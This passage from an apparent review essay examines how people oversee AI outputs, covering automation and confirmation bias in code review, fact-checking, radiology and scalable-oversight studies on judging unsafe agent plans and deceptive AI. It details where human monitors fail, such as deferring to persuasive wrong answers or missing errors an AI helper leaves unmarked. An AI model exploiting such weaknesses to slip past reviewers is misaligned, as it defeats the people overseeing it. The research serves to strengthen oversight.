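Suspicion may not explain all of the extra time. The labelled passages were highlighted, and the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen of the 32 engineers used the prompt in their review, some to understand the code and others to check whether it did what the prompt asked. Those who were checking looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. A label with no prompt or highlighting might have had a smaller effect.

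The interviews suggest that trust can change what reviewers look for. Twenty engineers said they applied the same criteria to all the code, and 12 said they changed them for AI-labelled code. Among these 12, those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the program. Those who trusted it less concentrated on whether the logic was right. One engineer said that strangely complex code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but just looks strange if an AI did. A suspicious reviewer may therefore find more errors in the logic but overlook more code that will be hard to maintain.

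Khojah and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues (2020) in which a label also redirected attention. Reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when code changes were presented as machine-generated. The length of their eye movements again did not change significantly. Looking at the tests is a sensible response to doubt if the tests are good, but it leaves less attention for faults the tests don't cover.

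Rahman and colleagues describe three other label experiments, whose results differ:

- Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often. The supposed author was an automated repair tool from before the era of language models.
- Tang and colleagues told some of 28 students that a language model had written the code they were repairing. This increased some kinds of checking and improved performance.
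- Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject correct and incorrect revisions. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Singh and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of whether a label helps people catch errors, because it recorded decisions about revisions known to be right or wrong. It was also much larger than the other two. Tang and colleagues' positive result comes from people who were repairing code and had to make it work. Suspicion may lead to useful checks more reliably in that task than in a decision to accept or reject.

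### Learning from a model's record

A reviewer who works with the same model for months should be able to learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

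In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. The fifth conversation covered a question the student had felt unsure about. This time the adviser always disagreed with the student, and it was right for about half of the students. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in the next. The table shows how many students agreed with the adviser at the end of the fifth conversation.

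| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Students who did not | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Even with feedback, most students gave in to the adviser that had always been wrong, although its record was a good reason to choose the other answer.

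The students who got no feedback could tell false claims from true ones to some extent. In their first conversation, when the adviser disagreed with them on a question they felt confident about, they adopted its answer 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. At the end of the experiment, they also rated the adviser that had always been wrong as incorrect more often, at 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0 for the one that had always been right. Whatever they noticed did not make them more careful with the adviser's next claim.

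In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues made the final test harder for the adviser by choosing the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. In this test, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who got feedback, 67% accepted the wrong answer if the adviser had always been right before, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust in the adviser started high and fell only when students learned the correct answers.

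The design made it unusually difficult for students to learn how reliable the adviser was without feedback. Every student had been wrong about two of the first four questions, and the adviser agreed with every student on two of them. A student who judged the adviser by how often it agreed with them would therefore have given the same score to one that was always right and one that was always wrong. A specialist who is right 90% of the time could judge an adviser much more accurately this way. The students were also looking for answers rather than checking the adviser's work, and the adviser had been told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up.

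Still, the result helps explain why three wrong figures at the start had no effect on Beck and colleagues' participants, who also got no feedback. In the visual search experiments, too, people's criterion shifted more when they learned after each item whether they had been right. Without feedback, reviewers may go on trusting a model that errs often if they can't recognise its errors.

### Seeing better or objecting more

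Suspicious reviewers may catch more flaws because they check more or think harder, and so get better at telling flawed work from sound work, or just because they lower their threshold for objecting to anything. Beck and colleagues' sceptics caught more wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones, as a lower threshold would predict. Their higher accuracy doesn't necessarily show that they were better at telling the two apart, because four of the seven figures were wrong, and objecting more often raises accuracy when most of the work is flawed.

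The table illustrates this with two invented reviewers who are equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones (d′ = 1). The trusting reviewer, with a criterion of 0.4, catches 54% of flaws and wrongly rejects 18% of sound outputs. The suspicious reviewer, with a criterion of −0.2, catches 76% of flaws and wrongly rejects 38% of sound outputs.

| | Four in seven outputs flawed | One in 20 outputs flawed |
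|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the trusting reviewer | 66% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the suspicious reviewer | 70% | 62% |
| Extra flaws the suspicious reviewer catches, per 1,000 outputs | 125 | 11 |
| Extra false alarms the suspicious reviewer raises, per 1,000 outputs | 85 | 188 |

The accuracies in the first column are close to the average of about 67% among Beck and colleagues' participants. Sceptics could therefore have outperformed the others by several points without being any better at telling right figures from wrong ones. If the model erred in one of every 20 outputs, the same readiness to object would make them much less accurate, and each extra flaw they caught would come with about 17 extra false alarms. The sceptics may also have been better at telling right from wrong, but their higher accuracy alone does not show this.

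The experiments on an adviser's track record are clearer evidence of a change in criterion. Feedback made students resist an adviser that had been wrong, but it did not help them tell its true claims from its false ones in the last conversation. Overall, the students who got feedback adopted the adviser's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that was not significant. Their accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. The adviser was right for about half of them, so those who had learned to distrust it sometimes rejected good advice.

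The one hint of better discrimination came from students whose adviser had been right half the time. Compared with students whose adviser had always been wrong, they moved their confidence more in response to true claims than to false ones. A mixed record may encourage people to judge each claim on its merits, because neither accepting nor rejecting everything will work. However, the corresponding difference in the answers they chose was not quite significant, and Jones and colleagues advise caution.

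### What suspicion costs

False alarms do more harm in some kinds of review than in others. Querying a correct running cost in the bus brief wastes a few minutes, but changing it to a wrong figure adds an error that the AI did not make, and a reader who knows that a person checked the brief has less reason to look for it. Beck and colleagues measured needless corrections by counting the correct figures that participants rejected. In ordinary data work, some of these would be replaced by wrong ones.

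In Rahman and colleagues' survey, the share of practitioners who would withhold approval over an unresolved doubt was more than twice as high for AI-written code as for human-written code. Withholding approval is prudent if AI-written code has more faults that reviewers can't resolve in time. Otherwise, sound changes will wait while somebody looks for more evidence, and reviewers will have less time for other work.

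Longer inspection has drawbacks too, even when it helps. In Beck and colleagues' data, participants who spent more time on the task accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate, but also rejected more correct ones. These are associations, and slower participants may simply have been more conscientious. If a team's reviewers spent 60% longer on every complex passage of AI-written code and found no additional errors, the team would lose that time without any gain in safety.

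Warnings and training meant to make reviewers more suspicious involve the same trade-off unless they also change how people check. Doubt can help reviewers tell correct outputs from flawed ones when it leads them to get new evidence. An engineer who distrusts a function and runs it on an awkward input learns something that rereading the code might never reveal, and can approve the function with more confidence if it works. Similarly, the analyst could learn from the operator's accounts whether the running cost in the bus brief needs correcting.

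## Do reviewers look for evidence that the AI is wrong?

New evidence helps only if it could show that the AI is wrong. Suppose the analyst doubts that the fare cut brought the new passengers to the bus line. They search for "fare cut increases bus passengers", find three cities where that happened, and approve the sentence. All three examples may be accurate, but the analyst would have found them whether or not the fare cut was responsible this time. A search for other changes in the same month would have turned up the railway closure.

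A check can become selective in this way even if the reviewer does not want a particular answer. The reviewer reads the AI's answer first and takes search terms from it. Those terms bring up pages about the things the answer mentions, and some of these pages support some of its claims. If nothing contradicts the answer, the reviewer counts that as confirmation, even though the searches were unlikely to find a contradiction.

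In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between trying to verify an answer and succeeding. Nearly every experiment they reviewed measured whether people relied on the AI, but few directly measured whether people doubted it or how they checked its answers.

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did it at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Such a comparison is less useful if the AI used the same sources. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users of Microsoft's Copilot often assumed that it ran a web search and summarised the results, and many would check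 its answers with the same search engines. If Copilot had repeated an error from a popular page, they could find that page and mistake it for a second source.

### What people open when they check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. A button beside the chatbot opened Google's results for the question. A browser extension logged every page the participants visited, so the study did not rely on them to report what they had opened.

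Most of the 199 participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Eighty-two consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open these sites. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether participants checked it. They checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were poor judges of which questions were. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its answer more often, even when it was right.

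Opening more of these websites did not predict accuracy, though consulting other AI tools did. This is partly because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered with the *Anopheles* mosquito. Someone who searched for deadly animals could easily find support for the mosquito and miss that "single" meant one individual animal. Web searches probably help more with ordinary questions.

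The log also gives reason to doubt what people say about their checking. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common ways people said they checked. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot always supplied links, but the linked pages made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened.

A list of the pages people visited does not show what they were looking for or how they interpreted what they read. Searching can also make a false claim more convincing. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

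### Twenty minutes of research per question

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people much more time to check. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or about 16 hours per person. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers.

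Participants first estimated how probable each answer was. They then read an answer with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, a now-outdated OpenAI model, and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question without using AI and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but the researchers told participants only that it was correct most of the time. Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check each answer. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers.

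| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Participants who saw its answer | 74% |
| Participants who also saw its research questions | 73% |
| People who saw no AI answer | 73% |

Participants would have done just as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without doing any research. On average, their research made them more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong.

According to the longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), participants' confidence in wrong answers rose in both waves of the experiment. The researchers told the first 67 participants to use any time left after reaching a conclusion to verify claims in the AI's answer, which could have encouraged them to look for support for it. The other 39 did not receive that instruction and got a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still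 rose.

Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research, perhaps together with the reasoning they had read, gave them some help in telling wrong answers from right ones. It did not help enough to make them more accurate than the model.

Participants' written summaries suggest why. One found nothing that "specifically disputed" the AI's answer, took this as proof, and concluded that they could have put its probability at 100%, although the answer was wrong. Another could not follow the legal material and leaned towards the AI's answer, reasoning that AI is right more often than not.

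GPT-4's research questions did not help either. Participants who received them moved as far towards its wrong answers as the others, and less far towards its right ones. For each of the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, an expert judged which of its six research questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. Only 39% were, or 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. For one Lojban sentence, four of the six were only requests to check translations GPT-4 had already given. Checking these could reveal a mistranslated word, but not something GPT-4 had failed to consider.

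The researchers recorded participants' screens, but they did not report how often people searched for evidence against the AI's answer. Selective searching is therefore an inference from the probabilities and summaries. Participants may instead have searched fairly but read too much into what they found.

### How much should an unsuccessful search reassure a reviewer?

A reviewer who looks for a contradiction and finds none can reasonably become more confident in the output. The increase should depend on how likely the search was to expose an error.

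Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 750 right and 250 wrong, and a reviewer searches for evidence on each one. The search exposes 30% of the wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, so the reviewer catches 75 wrong answers and misses 175. Of the 925 answers for which the reviewer finds no contradiction, 750 (81%) are right. Finding no contradiction should therefore raise the reviewer's confidence in an answer from 75% to 81%.

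In general, if a is the probability that the answer is right before the search, and s is the probability that the search would expose an error if there were one, confidence after finding nothing should be:

a / [a + (1 − a)(1 − s)]

With a at 75%, this gives:

| Share of wrong answers the search would expose | Confidence after finding no contradiction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 60% | 88% |
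| 90% | 97% |

The search would have to catch 84% of wrong answers to justify 95% confidence. The participant who was ready to say 100% was treating the search as if it caught every error. A second search with similar terms would add little, because it would tend to miss the same errors.

Finding support for an answer can be equally weak evidence that it is right. Suppose a reviewer is 75% confident in an answer and would find some support for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Finding support should raise their confidence only to 77%. The analyst's three cities are weak evidence because the search would probably have found them even if the fare cut had made no difference to this bus line.

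### Reasonable deference or confirmation bias?

Reviewers can accept a wrong answer without confirmation bias, because justified trust in a usually correct model will sometimes lead to error. How their confidence changes during the research is a better indicator of bias.

In the example, a reviewer who researches a wrong answer has a 70% chance of finding nothing and becoming 81% confident in it, and a 30% chance of exposing the error and losing all confidence in it. Average confidence in wrong answers therefore falls from 75% to 57%, even though most reviewers become more confident. More generally, research cannot raise reviewers' average confidence in wrong answers if they correctly understand how informative their searches are. Reasonable deference therefore does not explain why average confidence in wrong answers rose in Recchia and colleagues' experiment.

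Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but there are at least two others. Participants may have given GPT-4's answer too little weight when they first read it and moved toward it later, whatever their research showed. Or the sources they could find and understand may have supported the wrong answer. A model that learned largely from text on the web may tend to make mistakes where that text is misleading, so even an unbiased search by a non-expert could lead to the same mistake. Comparing participants with people who researched the same 12 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would help separate these explanations.

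Seeing GPT-4's answers may have affected how well participants did. Of the ten people who worked without AI, two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who saw the answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of those who saw the answers were much closer together, as one would expect if both good and bad researchers mostly accepted them. But ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held the best researchers back.

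### When deferring looks like successful oversight

Confirmation bias and deference matter for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which suggested that they had learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

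Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation. On questions that tested factual knowledge, people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Conversations that ended in a correct answer contained an average of 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong answer. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

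People probably asked the model more about harder questions, so this does not show that questioning it made them less accurate. But the result is also not what one would expect if their success came mainly from cross-examination. Conversation length was unrelated to accuracy in a second task, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. They could not already know those answers, so the simple strategy was of little use.

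A hypothetical example shows why this strategy stops working as models improve. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers on the other 60. The model gets 25 wrong, including ten of the 40 that the reviewer knows. The reviewer corrects those ten, so the pair get 85 right, up from the model's 75. A later model gets only five wrong, all among the 60 the reviewer doesn't know. The pair now get 95 right, but the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 40% to zero.

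### Selective searching and selective interpretation

Experts often have their own view before they see the AI's, so they may try to confirm that view rather than the AI's. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, using an experiment in which pathology experts estimated shares of tumour cells first alone and then with an AI. This is probably the same experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues use to illustrate strong automation bias.

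Participants gave the AI's estimate more weight when it shared their mistake. The researchers examined cases in which a participant's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's first one, and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, compared with 0.25 for the participant's own. When the AI's estimate was further away, its weight was 0.43, compared with 0.47 for the participant's own.

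Some of this may be sensible, because an estimate far from an expert's own is more likely to be wrong. The comparison is also uneven, since the researchers required the AI to be wrong in the same direction only in the first set of cases. They had expected a ten-second countdown to strengthen the bias, but it made participants rely more on the AI overall and weakened the link between agreement and acceptance.

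An AI's agreement can make a reviewer's own error very hard to catch. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong judgement after the AI had agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

A study of psychiatrists, also described by Rosbach and colleagues, provides more direct evidence of selective searching. It classed 13% of them as searching for information that supported their first diagnosis while neglecting evidence against it, and this made a wrong diagnosis more likely. The study did not involve AI.

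People can also be biased in how they interpret evidence they have already found. *What Was I Thinking?* reports eye-tracking experiments in which pathologists graded cell nuclei in prostate cancer, and the arrangement of the surrounding tissue influenced their grades. They also looked at somewhat different nuclei, but this could explain only about a tenth of the difference in their grades. Most of the bias must have come from how they judged what they saw. Likewise, an analyst might read about the railway closure and dismiss it because the fare cut already seems a good enough explanation.

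Showing people the case against an AI's answer should help if they rarely come across it otherwise. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment in which 192 people discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could not search the web. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the others, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Their higher accuracy when the model was wrong was found in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication.

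People in this experiment sometimes did find evidence against the model. Its preferred answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right. In 20 of these cases, the model had given the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from what it told them, or did both. The researchers had taught everyone to restart the conversation and ask again in different ways. This method depends on the model being inconsistent, so it would not expose a wrong answer that the model gave every time.

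## Does help from a second AI make reviewers better at catching errors?

A reviewer who might miss the evidence against an AI's answer can ask a second AI to look for errors. The second AI may mark suspicious passages or give a verdict on the whole output, and both change what the reviewer expects of each item. Suppose it checks the bus brief and highlights only the running cost. The analyst will check the cost, but will probably read the sentence about the fare cut with less doubt because the second AI looked for errors and didn't flag it.

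### What a missing mark implies

Suppose 10% of outputs contain a flaw, and the second AI marks 80% of the flawed outputs and 20% of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 outputs, it marks 80 flawed and 180 sound ones, so 31% of the marked outputs are flawed. It leaves 20 flawed and 720 sound ones unmarked, so 2.7% of those are flawed. The reviewer now has a different expected flaw rate for each group, and checking the unmarked outputs resembles searching for rare targets, where people miss the largest share of targets.

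Even a perfectly rational reviewer would object less readily to unmarked outputs. The table shows the catch rates of a reviewer with d′ = 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally harmful and uses the best criterion for each group. These rates apply if the helper and the reviewer don't tend to miss the same flaws.

| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 flaws the helper marks | 46% | 72% |
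| The 20 flaws it leaves unmarked | 46% | 21% |
| All 100 flaws | 46% | 62% |

The false-alarm rate is 1.8% in both columns, so this reviewer is clearly better off with the marks, despite catching fewer than half as many of the unmarked flaws as before. A lower catch rate on unmarked flaws therefore doesn't prove automation bias. The marks do harm when the helper is worse than the reviewer thinks. If it marked only 40% of flawed outputs and the reviewer still assumed 80%, the overall catch rate would be 42%, lower than without help. This risk is greater with subtle flaws, because a helper that finds most errors may still find few of the subtle ones.

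### Where radiologists look when an AI marks the image

Radiologists have long used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks possible abnormalities on a scan. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which contained a single nodule or mass. The researchers drew boxes on the images and presented the boxes as the output of an AI with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The boxes surrounded 96 of the lesions and missed the other 24. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same images without boxes.

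When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, so the boxes apparently didn't lead them to skip the rest of the image. But they always read the images with boxes first, so they may have searched more widely because the images were new to them. The eye-tracking results cover only correctly marked lesions, so they don't show how radiologists searched when the AI had missed something.

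In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without a commercial AI. With the AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 looking at lesions. Although they looked at less of the breast, their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly.

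The way the two systems displayed their marks may explain part of the difference. The mammogram readers had to click a button to see the marks. The researchers, quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, said the readers may have begun with their usual search and looked at the marked regions only after clicking.

The radiologists also saw an overall risk category for each examination. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says a low score "likely reassured radiologists" and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. But a low score on a mammogram with cancer would reassure them too.

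### Lesions the AI leaves unmarked

One of the three radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' study seems to have assumed that areas without a box were clear. In the 12 X-rays that contained a lesion but no box, this radiologist found two lesions (16.7%) with the display on and eight (66.7%) without it. In another 12 X-rays, the lesion was unmarked and a box surrounded something harmless. The published percentages imply that the radiologist found none of these lesions with the display on and eight without it.

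| Lesions this radiologist found | With boxes | Without boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 96 correctly marked | 95 | 79 |
| Of the 24 unmarked | 2 | 16 |
| Of all 120 | 97 | 95 |

This radiologist had come to agree with the AI on nearly every image, and ended up with a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 81.7%, almost exactly those of the boxes. An organisation that looked only at the last row would miss this and conclude that the boxes made almost no difference, or helped a little. The other two radiologists found slightly more lesions in the 12 X-rays without a box when the display was on (eight compared with seven, and seven compared with five). One reader is too few to show how common such close agreement with the AI is, but the example shows how an average can conceal it.

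In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) report a similar loss among ten experienced readers from England's breast screening programme. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

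Automation bias may not account for the whole drop in sensitivity. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they raised fewer false alarms despite the AI's marks. They may have become more reluctant to report anything in the second round, either because of the AI or because they had seen the cases before, which would also have lowered their sensitivity.

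In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera that films the bowel, and a doctor reviews thousands of images. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026) compared reading 249 of these videos with and without boxes an AI drew around possible lesions. The two readers found 98.8% of lesions with the boxes and 86.4% without them. They took 13.7 minutes per video with the boxes and 17.9 without.

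Although the readers reviewed every video in full, they recorded no lesion that the AI had not marked. The AI left few lesions unmarked because the researchers had set it to draw nearly 1,500 boxes per video, 63% of them false. The catch rates are also somewhat too high, because the researchers counted only lesions that at least one of the two readings had found. Still, the boxes clearly helped the readers, who contributed by rejecting the false ones.

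### Wrong marks and wrong verdicts

An AI can also mislead reviewers by objecting to something sound or proposing the wrong answer. The best-known experiment is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

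Wrong suggestions affected even experts in this experiment, but the results don't show how many errors the suggestions caused. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product.

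Later experiments that compared readings with and without AI had more varied results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans, some of which carried false AI marks. The false marks reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Experts may find it easier to reject a mark on one vessel than a rating of a whole mammogram, because the mark shows them exactly where to look.

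Reviewers who change their minds after seeing an AI's opinion may be deferring to it, or they may have noticed something they missed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments. When residents changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

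Reviewers can be more critical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms already marked by a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI, after adjusting for whether the first reader was right. Telling the radiologists whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist also raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

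Despite this scepticism, final accuracy was lower after an AI first reader (81%) than after a radiologist (85%), because the AI raised more false alarms. The radiologists' advantage in correcting the AI also came mainly from rejecting its false marks. Across both kinds of first reader, they rejected 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. The missed cancers were probably harder to see, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the radiologists also had no mark prompting them to look again at those cancers. Scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

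### An AI that gradually fails

People may keep following an AI helper after it stops working properly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with suggestions from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its suggestions to be right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, each sound and its on-screen picture also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

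The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Following the AI every time in the last block would have given a score of zero, so they must have resisted it to some extent. But from the second block onwards, they did worse with the AI than physicians did without it.

The evidence comes from half of the participants, who answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. The accuracy of their first answers did not change significantly over the four blocks, but their final answers got worse. Fatigue and the mismatched pictures can't be the whole explanation, because the same physicians had just judged the same recordings better without the AI.

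In the last block, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the suggestion first. The change in results over the four blocks differed significantly between the two groups, but the published averages and spreads suggest that the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't support making people judge first, though it doesn't show that this is harmful.

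The physicians became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. They seem to have taken disagreement partly as a sign that they were wrong themselves, which was reasonable if they believed what the researchers had told them. A physician who is right 80% of the time and disagrees with an independent system that is right 96% of the time should expect the system to be right in 86% of their disagreements.

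But participants could have noticed the system's decline from how often they disagreed with it. This physician would disagree on about two sounds in ten with a system that worked as described, and on about eight in ten with one that was always wrong. Such a large increase should raise doubts about the system even without the correct answers. Yet only 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 37.5% did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

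### AI help in overseeing AI

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help on tasks closer to the oversight of AI systems. Its 416 participants made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether an AI was being deceptive, and others tested facts, reasoning or cultural knowledge. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

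Some participants worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short justification. Nothing indicated which one the model ranked highest. Participants working alone answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for those who saw the candidates and 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

The small difference between the two groups of people conceals two larger ones. Where Sonnet was wrong, 36.7% of the answers from people working alone were correct, compared with 20.6% from people who saw the candidates. Where Sonnet was right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the candidates. Converted into numbers of correct answers per 1,000 questions, the results are:

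| Correct answers from people | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 653 questions Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 questions Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

People gained 48 correct answers on questions Sonnet had got right (first row) and lost 56 on questions it had got wrong (second row). These nearly cancel out in an average, but an organisation that already has Sonnet's answers would learn nothing new from the 48 gained, whereas the 56 lost could have corrected Sonnet's mistakes.

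The other kind of help divided each question into smaller ones. Google's Gemini answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. This raised people's overall accuracy to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong was again much lower than without help (21.8% compared with 36.2%). People often had little to do except approve Gemini's work. On the questions about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

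People working alone identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for those who saw candidate answers and 84.9% for those who got the smaller questions. But both kinds of help made people more accurate on safe plans. The help may have made people more reluctant to call a plan unsafe, which would explain why they caught fewer unsafe plans and also raised fewer false alarms.

Offering alternatives did little to counter Sonnet's errors. On the deception questions, when Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but another candidate was right, participants who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. Participants could not see the ranking, so they weren't simply following it. Perhaps Sonnet's arguments for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or the same features of the question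 led both the participants and Sonnet to the wrong answer.

### What the comparison can and can't show

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They collected the data for each condition in a separate study, and their records do not establish that they assigned participants to conditions at random, so the people who worked alone may have been more knowledgeable or more careful than those who got help. On some tasks, few people worked alone. For example, only 11 people made all the unaided judgements about unsafe plans.

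People who got help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were adopting its answers. Differences in general ability can't easily explain the whole pattern. But the size of the effect is less certain than the precise percentages make it look.

The effect of the help may also depend on what it replaced. The largest drop was on a set of factual questions, where people who saw candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower than those who worked alone. Sonnet could not search the web when it wrote the candidates, and the researchers do not know how many participants did. If people working alone looked the answers up and the others relied on the candidates, the help replaced a better source. The overall decline came entirely from this set, since people who saw candidates did slightly better on average on the remaining questions.

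### AI critics

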